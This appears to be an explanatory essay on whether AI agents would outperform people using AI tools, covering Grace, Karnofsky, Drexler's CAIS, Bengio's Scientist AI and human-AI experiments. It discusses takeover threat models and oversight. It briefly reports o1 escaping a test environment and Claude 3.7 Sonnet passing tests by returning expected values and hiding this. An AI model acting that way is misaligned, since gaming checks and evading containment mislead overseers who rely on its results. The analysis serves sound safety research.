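# Would AI agents outperform humans who use non-agentic AI tools?

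## Grace's argument and what would follow from it

An AI agent takes a goal from someone, works out the steps and carries them out itself. A tool AI returns an answer, a prediction or a plan, and leaves the choice and the action to a person. In August 2022 the researcher Katja Grace, of the AI Impacts project, argued that agents should be compared with people who use AI tools, rather than with people who have no such help, as they often are. She reasoned that people will have AI tools about as advanced as the agents, and that a person who uses them may do nearly as much as an agent can.

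The claim is one of many that Grace (2022) makes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which looks for gaps in the argument that advanced AI endangers human existence (the "x-risk" of the title). As Grace lays that argument out, superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning that they push toward particular outcomes, and those outcomes will probably be very bad by human standards. Such systems will then be able to take control of the future from humans, either in a rapid catastrophe or by gradually gathering power and resources, because they are so much more intelligent than people. The point about tools bears on this last step, because human-level capability "is a moving target", as Grace writes, and depends on what tools people have.

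Grace uses art as an example. By 2022, image generators let a person produce a picture from a line of text. If someone had then built an agent that made art on its own, it would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but "perhaps hardly faster" than one of late 2022, who also had a generator. Grace reasons that if people keep getting tool versions of each new capability, agents may never have an overwhelming lead on important tasks, though they might.

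### Tools, agents and supervised agents

The usual form of the distinction between tool and agent comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, an AI risk organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In it, Karnofsky described each kind of system as a pair of instructions. Both systems first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well.

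Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings. IBM's Watson answered aloud on the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its top candidate answers with their scores. Karnofsky thought programmers could make this change in nearly all software, and he expected general AI to allow it as well.

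Karnofsky cared about the distinction for safety reasons, since a system that only displays its results has no reason to trick anyone. Grace uses it to ask how much performance is lost by displaying A instead of executing it. On Karnofsky's description the calculation is identical, so any loss has to come afterwards, while a person reads, decides and acts. That makes a small gap seem plausible, but the description has planning happen only once, before any action. A system that acts, looks at the result and plans again repeats the pair of instructions many times, and a human user would have to read a summary each time.

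Karnofsky came to rely less on the distinction between tools and agents. He had guessed that it might explain why so few experts worried about AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that he had dropped that guess because he had concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

Much AI use fits neither description because it involves a supervised agent, which does the work itself while a person directs, checks or approves it. A programmer who lets the system edit and run code, then reviews the changes before accepting them, is supervising an agent, whereas asking for a function and pasting it into a file is tool use. Karnofsky had already described how a tool could become more like an agent. Writing about how a tool might gather new data, he suggested that its makers could drop particular steps of human review once those steps had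 proved reliable.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen's essay in favour of agents, defines tool AI strictly, as AI whose every action a human approves and executes. It warns that operational pressure leads overseers to approve actions automatically. An overseer who approves everything adds delay but no judgement. This makes supervised agents hard to use as evidence on Grace's question. The person still sets the goal and can stop the work, which is what matters for human control, but the agent chooses the steps, so a good result does not show that a person with tools would have achieved it.

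### What agents have that people with tools lack

Grace grants agents three advantages:

- There may be no equivalent tool, for instance if developers cannot train a system to some level of ability without an agent emerging.
- An agent has the final goal at hand throughout, so it can fit every step to that goal, while a tool working on one part of a job has only that part.
- People use an ability of their own minds more smoothly than they use a separate tool, and Grace expects the same difference between an agent's built-in abilities and a person's tools.

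Grace says only that the missing tool and the fit to the goal may or may not matter much. That is too little, especially on the missing tool, because the whole comparison assumes that tools keep up. Without the generator, the artist of late 2022 would face as wide a gap as in 2015. (Eric Drexler's model of general AI as many systems that each perform bounded tasks, set out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), is partly an argument that tools could keep up.) The fit to the goal looks easier to fix, since a person can tell the tool what the work is for. Someone who asks for a translation without mentioning that it will go on a warning label gets a sentence less suited to the purpose. One more line of typing would fix this, but the person has to think of it.

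Grace explains smoothness by comparing people who can multiply quickly in their heads with people who have to get out a calculator. The first group will multiply more often, and Grace guesses that they make better rough estimates and buy cheaper groceries. But they do not make materially better decisions about large sums, because then the calculator is worth fetching, and the delay is tiny compared with the time the whole decision takes.

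Suppose an agent needs time T for a task, and a person with tools needs the same time plus a handling time h for each of n uses of the tool. The person then takes 1 + nh/T times as long as the agent. If h is ten seconds, a person who uses a calculator once in a five-second comparison of two prices in a shop takes three times as long as the agent. For a mortgage decision that takes twenty hours, a hundred uses add only 1.4%.

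These figures are invented, but the formula also shows where the reasoning could fail. The person does well in the mortgage example because n is small relative to T. In a large project made of thousands of short steps, with a hand-over at each, n grows along with T, so the project's size does not reduce the person's relative disadvantage. T could also shrink. If the agent worked a hundred times faster, the twenty hours would become twelve minutes, but the person would read and type no faster than before. Even if the tool did everything else at the agent's speed, the person would take more than twice as long as the agent with the same hundred uses.

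Grace predicts from the calculator example that, if the argument is right, agents will have substantial advantages in rapid interaction with people and in fast-changing strategic situations, while tool AI does most of the large one-off work, "such as advanced science". This could be checked in mathematics, where agents have since been working on hard problems. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a reply to the essay, rejects the part about science, arguing that AI that reasons as well as humans and a hundred times faster would not wait for human brains. The reply links this to an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, and predicts that the human contribution to research will quickly fall to near zero once such a loop begins. It suggests that belief in this loop may be the main crux behind many of the gaps Grace sees.

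The objection is strongest where the speed of thinking limits the speed of the work. Where the work depends on a clinical trial or the construction of a factory, an agent and a person using AI tools both have to wait for it to finish. Grace makes a related point elsewhere in the essay. She imagines a burst of AI-driven science that is "lightning fast" only where thought was the bottleneck, and gives medicine as an example of a field where it was not.

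### From a smaller gap to a slower loss of control

Grace says she is not arguing that humans would win. A reader commenting below the essay objected that if AI is superior to a human, then two AIs working together must beat a human working with an AI. Grace could accept this without weakening her argument, because it leaves open how large the AIs' advantage would be. In a June 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds*, she said that a human with tools is probably less effective than an agent with the same capabilities in its head, but that it was less clear the agent's advantage would be huge.

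Grace argues that if agents outperform people with non-agentic tools only slightly, a firm or government gives up little by keeping people in charge. The pressure to let AI systems gather power is then weaker, so people lose control more slowly, and other forces could prevent the loss altogether. Grace's examples are subsidies for human involvement and measures that put AI systems at an economic disadvantage. A modest tax could cancel the difference if an agent did a job 5% more cheaply than a person with tools, but hardly any tax would if it did the job fifty times more cheaply. Grace also suggests that people may distrust agents whose values they cannot verify, and may prefer humans with tools where the loss in performance is mild.

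The weakest step in Grace's argument is the inference from a small performance gap to weak economic pressure. Another reader pointed out that AI only slightly better at business could still out-compete most people almost at once, which is correct in a market where the best offer takes nearly every customer. A 5% edge repeated in every contract may decide who survives. Grace partly concedes this, writing that mildly superior AI systems might still out-compete humans, "just more slowly". A small gap would therefore give people more time, but they would still need subsidies or rules.

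The art example compares one agent with one artist, but the number of agents matters too. An artist can attend to only so many pictures, while the supply of computing power limits how many agents can run. In the Hear This Idea interview, Grace moved toward counting cognitive labour, meaning how much thinking by people, tools and agents together serves each set of goals. By that measure, the outcome depends partly on how computing power is divided between agents and tools, including tools that keep the agents in check. A small gap on each task would then not be very reassuring if agents did most of the world's thinking for goals of their own. Grace did not offer the idea as a lasting solution, and had earlier estimated a chance of about 19% that AI destroys the world, a figure that may have risen since.

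### Replies to the argument

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (October 2022), Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein call a system goal-directed if its behaviour brings about some objective fairly reliably. A tool that only suggests plans may not meet this definition, but the tool together with the person who carries out the plans does, and they apply the risk argument to that pair. They do not defend the claim that AI agents would outperform humans who use non-agentic tools.

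Their reason is that the danger comes from the difficulty of the objective. Driving a car across town takes no new ideas, but an objective that humanity currently cannot reach requires a plan that nobody has found (one of their examples of a hard goal is preventing all diseases). They argue that most such plans include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. A person who carries out those steps on a tool's advice does the same damage as an agent would.

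This doesn't challenge Grace's estimate of the gap. If anything, it favors her estimate, since it assumes that people with tools can achieve what agents achieve. It does weaken the inference from a small gap to safety, and how much depends on whether the person can judge the plan. Karnofsky's tool lists the likely intermediate outcomes of an action, so a user who finds fraud among them can refuse. But *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* relays Stuart Armstrong's worry that the summary may leave out the very drawback the user would care about. A user who cannot follow the plan can still reject it, but has little basis for deciding whether to do so.

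Jenner and Treutlein also object that Grace takes "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human. They see no reason why development should stop there, because people want hard things done and competition keeps making those things harder. For example, once one political party has an AI system that places election advertisements well, the other party needs a better one. Jenner and Treutlein argue that some systems will eventually be able to overpower humanity.

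The election example is surprisingly close to Grace's own point, because each side's AI cancels the other's lead. More capable AI does not by itself widen the gap between agents and people with tools, since the tools improve too. The gap widens if the limiting factor becomes a human ability, such as reading speed, that doesn't improve with new models. In the discussion under the response, a reader argued that the level of capability needed for a takeover also rises as people learn to control AI and use some systems to check others. One of the two authors agreed that the response had not dealt with this well, but expected AI to advance much faster than people's ability to handle it. The disagreement is about relative rates of progress, which neither side had measurements for in 2022.

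Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, replied briefly on Twitter to Grace's suggestion that much useful AI might not be strongly goal-directed. He wrote that "narrow non-optimizers can exist but won't matter", an optimizer being a system that searches for whatever best serves its objective. He added that ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins in living cells, show that "cognition-bound superpowers exist", meaning powers far beyond present technology that better thinking alone would make possible.

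Ribosomes are good evidence that there is room for improvement, but not about whether agents or people with tools would make the improvements first, since a biologist with a strong enough design tool could make them too. Soares's claim that non-optimizers would not matter follows if agents far outperform everyone who uses tools, but that is the point in dispute, and Soares gave no argument for it. The claim does show a danger in reasoning from the typical task. Even if tool AI did nearly all of the world's work, the outcome could still depend on the few activities where agents lead by a lot, and Grace predicts that these would include fast-changing strategic situations.

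## Theoretical arguments about the size of the gap

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that AI could do everything people want without being a single general agent. He proposes comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which many systems each perform a bounded task and together cover whatever people want done. A service is any useful behaviour, regardless of how it is produced. Language translation is a typical service because the task ends once the system has produced the translated text. An excellent translation system might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but developers who optimise it for quality and cost push it to use that knowledge only to translate.

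General ability comes from automating research. Advances in AI will gradually automate human tasks of every kind, including the parts of AI research that people still do. AI services will then include developing new services. When a customer wants something that no existing system does, development services interpret the request, then build, test and monitor a new system. The collection of services can therefore take on any task, although no single service can. In this picture, AI improves AI without any system rewriting itself, because research systems produce better algorithms and training methods for the next generation of products.

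Drexler concludes that general, self-modifying agents "offer no compelling value". He argues that a system would have to be good at building AI before it could improve itself into a general agent, and its owners could instead use that skill to make any product they liked. Customers want things like a spacecraft design or a proof, and no single job requires every ability a general agent would have. He still expects people to build such agents unless somebody prevents it, because so many want to.

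Drexler's comparison differs from Grace's. He compares one general agent with a pool of services, some of which are themselves small agents, and people don't make every decision in the pool. They can guide research by setting objectives and judging results, monitor it for danger, or participate in it directly, which may slow it down. Drexler argues that guidance and monitoring need not cause delays, and he treats participation as optional. Basic AI research, the fastest part of CAIS, could therefore run mostly without people, which makes it more like a supervised agent than a person with tools. Even if a single general agent has little advantage over a set of narrower systems, people who make the decisions themselves might fall far behind both.

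### Speed

The economic half of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that says the total gain from speeding up one step of a process is limited by the steps left unchanged. In the essay's example of high-frequency trading, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the firm's speed. This puts the firm at a severe disadvantage against a rival with no overseer.

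The handling-time formula from the calculator example gives the size of the handicap. Let M be the machine's time, including any experiments or construction, and let H be all the time that people spend reading, deciding and approving while the machine waits. An agent that makes the same decisions in negligible time is faster by a factor of

(H + M) / M = 1 + H/M.

Suppose that people need two days in all:

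| Machine's time (M) | Agent's speed advantage when H = 2 days |
|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.03 |
| 6 days | 1.33 |
| 2 days | 2 |
| 6 hours | 9 |

The person works at the same speed in every row, so the advantage grows from 3% to ninefold only because the machines get faster. For this reason, the essay predicts that the reward for removing people will grow as AI improves. It adds that a firm might accept an AI that is worse than the person in many respects if the AI is much faster or cheaper.

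Drexler agrees about trading and missile defence, which he calls tactical, and expects competition to lead people to hand such decisions to machines. He thinks strategic decisions are different because the stakes are higher, the urgency is lower and the criteria are often unclear. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy provides for a very fast response. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. A leader in a hurry could scan a menu of good options and make what Drexler calls "a quick, gut choice".

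This reply holds only if M in the formula is large or humans make few decisions. A strategy that takes months to carry out has a large M, so a two-day deliberation adds little to the total time. But strategic work doesn't have to be slow. If AI cut the planning and execution of a corporate takeover from sixty days to six hours, the same deliberation would become the main delay.

Having people decide less often narrows the gap more. Suppose a machine takes one minute per step and a person takes ten minutes to review its work. An agent is then eleven times as fast as a machine whose every step is reviewed, but only 1.1 times as fast as one reviewed every hundredth step. The nuclear example works this way because people deliberate years in advance. But the machine chooses and acts alone between reviews, which makes it a supervised agent. Drexler's reply shows that people can keep control of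 strategy without losing much speed, but not that they can also keep making the decisions along the way.

The gap depends on quality as well as time. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) imagines a chief executive who cannot improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another AI's execution of it. The company would have no reason to keep the executive, and its owners might give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo, who wrote the piece after several conversations with Drexler, reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

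Whether the executive is useless depends on whether the goal is fixed in advance. Drexler points out that human preferences may not reduce to any known formula, so an adviser should offer options with different mixes of cost, benefit and risk. An executive who picks the plan with lower profit and fewer layoffs gives the system information it could not have computed from the accounts. In trading, the goal is already a number, so the person has little to add. M is also tiny in trading, so both disadvantages apply there.

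### Splitting up the task

A person can use tools only if the work has points where a person can step in. Drexler uses engineering design to illustrate how this might look. One component talks with the client and turns words and sketches into an informal description. Another turns the description into a technical specification and refines it with the client. A third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. Designs that pass further screening may then go into production. None of these components has the job of changing the world, and human involvement helps the work rather than slowing it down, because finding out what the client wants is part of designing.

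Ngo doubts that most difficult work can be divided so neatly among separate services. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind a general impression of Drexler's ideas that drew on wide background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another that wrote the essay. He accepts that AI may have parts, but he objects to requiring that people specify them or even understand how they connect. Developers already get better results by training a whole system at once and letting it find its own internal representations, because people aren't clever enough to design the best ones. He adds that many services would need the same abilities, so merging them would be more efficient.

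Drexler answers that a general agent would need the same functions and the same coordination between them, so combining them in one system hides the complexity without removing it. This is a good reason to doubt that a single agent is simpler, but it does not address Ngo's point about human comprehension. Two services could work about as well as a single agent if they exchanged long strings of numbers that no person can read, but a person could then no longer step in between them.

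The disadvantage of a person using tools therefore depends on where in the process the person steps in. An engineer who writes the brief for a bridge and picks one of three finished designs needs readable information only at the start and the end. An engineer who wants to approve each intermediate choice needs the system to translate its working into human terms every time, and may lose whatever does not translate. Grace's claim depends less on whether a task divides into many parts than on whether it has a few natural points at which a person can judge the work.

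A month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model. Developers have since built foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data and then adapted to particular jobs with prompts or a little further training. Drexler revisited his report in 2023 and acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems, whereas a single model could now translate, summarise, converse and write code. He thought this considerably weakened, but did not quite defeat, his argument that a general agent would be harder to build. He still saw no persuasive case that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than a structured group of systems, and he noted that adapting a general model to one task makes it cheaper and more reliable at that task.

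Foundation models support Grace's argument in one respect. If the same network can power both a chatbot and an agent, tools gain each new ability at about the same time as agents, and the artist in her example does not have to wait for a generator. But foundation models also make it easy to move from tools to agents. A company whose model is already good at answering questions can put it in a loop that carries out the model's suggestions. Under the original version of CAIS, someone would have had to assemble a general agent from many narrow parts.

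### Learning by acting

The arguments so far assume that the agent and the tool are equally good at thinking. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that the agent would be better, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run will learn more efficiently than one that takes whatever its makers give it. The agent would then be better even at answering questions, which is what the tool is meant to do.

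In active learning, a system chooses which examples people label, and in simple cases the benefit of choosing can be calculated. Suppose that every point on a line from 0 to 1 is "safe" up to some unknown threshold and "unsafe" beyond it. If a learner receives labelled points at random, the gap between the nearest points on either side of the threshold shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of points, so locating the threshold to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples. A learner that chooses its examples can ask about the midpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the threshold, and repeat. Each question halves the remaining interval, so the learner needs only about log₂(1/ε) examples. For an error of one in a thousand, that is about 10 examples instead of about 1,000.

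This is a toy problem with no wrong labels and a single threshold, and few real problems shrink so much. A person could also carry out the steps, since a tool can display the most informative next question and a chemist can run that experiment and type in the result. Ten such exchanges would be easy to manage, but ten million would be a great burden, and some learning needs that many. AlphaGo, the program that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, first learned to predict human experts' moves. It then played against itself, making moves that no person could have made on its behalf, and went from professional to superhuman level, partly because it reached positions that no human game in its data contained.

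But AlphaGo finished training before anyone needed to use it. A developer can let a system act millions of times in a simulator and then sell it as a tool that shows good moves to a human player. Drexler relies on this separation between learning an ability and exercising it. Learning by acting therefore widens Grace's gap only where the system has to learn on the job, for example in a laboratory where each result determines the next experiment and the experiments take seconds.

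The essay also offers what it calls a trivial proof that agents do at least as well as tools. An agent can match the tool by only answering, and can do better by acting when that helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and that it looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Even then, the proof doesn't show how much better the agent is, if at all. Branwen concedes that a reader could accept the proof and still think the two equally intelligent.

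More importantly for Grace, the proof compares an agent with a tool, not with a person who uses one. An agent can imitate a tool by not acting. To imitate a person using a tool, it would also have to supply whatever the person contributes, such as knowing what the client will accept.

In a reply to the essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that agentic and non-agentic systems specialise, and that training a very large model to predict static data is hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence. His example is GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. He estimates that 99.9% of the computation went into a predictor of the next piece of text, which a light addition turned into a chatbot. He does not dispute that people will build agents or that these will sometimes run without human involvement.

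If most of an AI system's ability lies in a predictor that never acts, people who use the predictor as a tool can have most of that ability too, which supports a small gap. But the predictor's share of computation does not measure its share of the system's ability. A short final stage of training might determine whether a system can finish a week-long project. The estimate also describes one early chatbot, and developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for how well its outputs or actions turn out. Barak's argument is strongest for questions that existing data can answer and weakest for skills that a system learns only through trial and error.

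### Training a tool that matches the agent

If highly capable AI always developed its own goals, people would have no purely non-agentic tool to use. The most developed attempt to avoid this is "Scientist AI", which the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They describe an agent as having intelligence, the means to act, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals, and limits the means to act to outputting probabilities. Its world model generates causal theories that would explain the available data, and its inference machine weighs those theories to estimate how likely a given answer to a question is to be true.

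Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, worked out when such a predictor should be safe. Its training data would distinguish "this author wrote that X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain human statements instead of imitating the people who made them. Training would never reward it for what happens in the world after it answers. The paper then proves a bound:

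probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors, before any training, among those that fit the training objective about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is modest, because nothing in training favours those errors. The bound is a theorem, but the small values of R and C are assumptions that would need testing on a real design. The paper also specifies what its data-labelling method must achieve, but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it.

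None of this shows that the predictor would be as capable as an agent. The accuracy results assume enough data and computation, so they don't predict how a Scientist AI would compare with an agent given the same resources. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* offers a reason for optimism based on Go, whose rules fit on a page of code but let a computer generate unlimited practice games. A good model of the world might likewise produce unlimited practice questions, giving the predictor the benefit of self-play without acting in the world. But the rules of Go were known in advance, and the paper acknowledges that this approach has worked less well when the system must first learn how its world works. It also acknowledges that nobody had tried the newer methods its proposal relies on at the scale of leading models.

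Bengio and colleagues also address the worry that non-agentic systems would lose out to systems that run experiments and use software. They propose that the predictor only predict, while humans or program code that people can inspect take the actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the surrounding software proposes to install a software patch and the predictor forecasts the consequences. If code takes the actions, the whole system is an agent again, though perhaps a safer one. If people take them, the comparison is Grace's, and the delay is again H. Either way, the design permanently gives up the advantage of training the predictor on the results of its own actions, because such training would void the safety argument.

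Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares expect attempts to make docile AI tools to fail. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and cannot choose what it produces. As training makes the systems more effective, they "tend to get more driven" and behave more like agents. For example, OpenAI's o1 model escaped its test environment during one test to fix a broken test. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem, and users reported that it hid this. Yudkowsky and Soares add that longer tasks require more initiative, and that customers and investors want systems that can do these tasks.

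These cases involve models that developers trained to complete tasks, a kind of training that Scientist AI would exclude. Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss that proposal, so their argument applies to it only if learning to predict, with enough training, also produces drive. Their commercial point is harder to answer. A company that can sell finished work has little reason to pay for a less direct form of training, especially while nobody knows how much it would reduce performance.

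Drive in a model would also make the tool unsafe more than it would widen the performance gap. A person can question a driven model and act on its answers, which may be as good as the ones an agent would use, but the person has to check them. If the model may hide its shortcuts, a programmer who could have skimmed its code in ten minutes might need two hours to check it for shortcuts. H would then grow twelvefold with no change in what the model can do.

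## Experiments comparing assisted people with AI alone

An experiment can measure the gap in Grace's claim only if it tests both people who use AI tools and AI working alone. Many experiments test only one of these. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field trial at the Chinese company Alibaba in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Chats that suited the AI system went either to an AI agent supervised by a worker or to a worker alone. The trial can show whether supervised agents beat unaided workers, but not how the agents would have done without supervision.

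In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had members of the public discuss a British policy by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and measured how far their agreement moved on a 100-point scale. AI systems moved it 6.0 points further than elite competitive debaters did. In a separate test with real donations to Save the Children, Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

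None of these persuaders had AI help while chatting, and the platform disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. Forty-three debaters later spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then competed again without AI help. The AI's lead fell to 4.1 points, and the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore compares AI with unaided people and provides little direct evidence about Grace's gap.

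In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI was held to the debaters' length and pace, it was no longer more persuasive than they were. Length and pace were changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each mattered. But the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, which suggests that length mattered more. A debater with a drafting tool could also send long messages full of claims. Reading a 294-word draft takes a little over a minute, less time than the debaters spent writing 54 words. Tools might therefore have closed much of the gap, but the experiment did not test them.

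### Pooled results

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with generative AI. AI agents keep it up to date by searching for papers, reading them, extracting the numbers, and following citations to and from every paper they include. By October 26, 2026, the agents had screened 15,495 records and kept 420 papers. Each paper had to be peer-reviewed and report scores for people alone and for people working with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage by hand, which they describe as a sanity check. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions it sampled and 83% of the decisions based on full texts.

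The analysis reports two quantities. Augmentation is the gain of the human-AI combination over the human alone. Synergy is its gain over whichever of the two does better alone, and is negative if the combination does worse. Both use Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that experiments with different scoring systems can be pooled:

g = J × (combination's mean score − comparison's mean score) / s.

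Here s is the standard deviation of individual scores, and J is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples.

Augmentation, the difference between assisted and unaided people, was 0.53 across 1,955 effect sizes. If scores are roughly normal, the average assisted person would be at about the 70th percentile of unaided people. Only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a test of AI alone. Across these, synergy, the difference between the combination and the better of the person or AI working alone, was −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). That would put the average combination near the 36th percentile of the better solo performer's scores. Dropping eight outlying experiments brings synergy to −0.20, or about the 42nd percentile. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, which covered mostly older, non-generative systems, found synergy of −0.23.

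But sometimes the human does better alone than the AI. Negative synergy then means that the AI made the person worse, which isn't evidence that agents would outperform assisted people. Synergy also looks a little worse than it is, because it is measured against the higher of two solo scores, and the higher score is more likely to have been lucky. The relevant cases for Grace's question are those where the AI was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 data, synergy was +0.46 where the human was better alone and −0.54 where the AI was. On the same assumption as before, −0.54 puts the average combination at about the 29th percentile of the AI's scores.

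That is the closest pooled estimate of Grace's gap, and it comes from mostly outdated systems. In the newer data, assistance helped people most where the AI alone was stronger than they were. So people do benefit from a better model, but standard deviations don't show how much of its lead they gain or whether the remaining gap matters in practice. If nearly everyone scores between 88% and 92% on a test, half a standard deviation may be less than one percentage point.

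### How much of the model's lead people capture

In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without a model's prediction. The data cover six settings and 8,723 reads, each of which is one clinician's judgement of one case. The data also include the model's predictions, so the accuracy of the model alone can be compared with that of the clinicians.

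The metric is the Brier reward, 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of disease and y is 1 if the disease is present and 0 otherwise. If a lesion is a melanoma, a clinician who puts the probability of melanoma at 80% scores 0.96, and one who puts it at 86% scores about 0.98.

Assisted clinicians scored higher than unaided ones in all six settings, and lower than the model in all six. Adding their gain to their remaining shortfall gives the model's original lead, so the share of the lead that assistance captured is

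gain / (gain + shortfall).

For melanoma, the gain was 0.0836 and the shortfall 0.0206. The model's lead was therefore 0.1042, and assistance captured about 80% of it. The same calculation for the other settings gives lower shares:

| Setting | Gain over unaided clinicians | Shortfall against the model | Share of lead captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, AI support | 0.0836 | 0.0206 | 80% |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 0.0713 | 0.0328 | 68% |
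| Chest X-ray, design 3, no patient history | 0.0185 | 0.0246 | 43% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | 0.0106 | 0.0157 | 40% |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no history | 0.0056 | 0.0175 | 24% |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | 0.0024 | 0.0143 | 14% |

These shares are rough. The melanoma gains and shortfalls each have a standard error of about 0.011, so a 95% interval for the 0.0206 shortfall runs from about zero to 0.042. If the gain is held fixed, the 80% share could be as low as two-thirds of the lead or as high as all of it. In both X-ray settings where readers had the patient's history, the gain could be zero.

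The shortfall varies much less than the share. It is between about 0.014 and 0.033 in every setting, while the model's lead ranges from 0.017 to 0.104, so assisted clinicians ended up a similar distance below the model whether its initial lead was large or small. In the melanoma setting with plain AI support, the shortfall is about the difference between giving a real melanoma a probability of 80% and giving it 86%. On accuracy alone, that supports Grace. But the Brier reward doesn't measure time, and a model that reads an image in seconds also saves nearly all of the clinician's work.

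### Why people fall short of the model

A person who accepted every answer would score exactly as well as the model. To do worse, people must overrule it and be wrong too often. For a yes-or-no question, suppose that the model is right with probability p, and that the person overrules a fraction o of its correct answers and a fraction c of its wrong ones. The combination is then right with probability

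p(1 − o) + (1 − p)c,

which is higher than p only if c/o is greater than p/(1 − p).

To improve on a model that is right 90% of the time, a person must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a correct one. Someone who corrects 40% of the errors but also rejects 10% of the correct answers lowers accuracy from 90% to 85%. The same person would break even with a model that is right 80% of the time. At 99%, the required ratio is 99 to 1. As models improve, people therefore have to get better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, or overrule the models less often.

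Radiologists are an example of people overruling good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 experiment in which AI predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement. A radiologist and a model can make the same mistake about a shadow on an image, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests.

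The opposite mistake is to accept wrong advice. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a data science competition in which several teams found that uncritically adopting AI-generated methods lowered their scores. The AI systems often proposed elaborate ways of processing the data that did worse when the teams tested them. A person who accepts a wrong answer does no worse on that question than the model alone, but misses a chance to make up for the correct answers they overrule.

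*HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of human-agent teams, counts the tasks gained and lost when the human role has more control. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, raising that control by one step turned 27 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures. Nearly all of the net gain came from coding, where 19 tasks were gained and 6 lost, compared with 8 gained and 7 lost in research.

Poor coordination may also hurt larger teams. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions with simulated people and found that adding collaborators could lower performance. Shared memory and a rule that a designated participant must approve certain actions improved performance, mainly in teams of three. Simulated people may not make the same mistakes as real people, so this is weak evidence about workplaces.

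### Where people added value

People can beat the required ratio if they notice things that the model misses. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested this with a game in which 69 participants managed a shop's stock. In each period someone has to decide how much to order, although demand changes and some deliveries arrive late or never. A standard formula suggests an order, and a language model can then accept or change the suggestion. The researchers compared several ways of dividing the decision, and scored each by its profit as a fraction of what a shop would earn if it met all demand and never had leftover stock:

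| Who makes the orders | Score |
|---|---|
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Person, advised by the formula and the model | 0.534 |
| Model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Model alone, using the formula | 0.482 |

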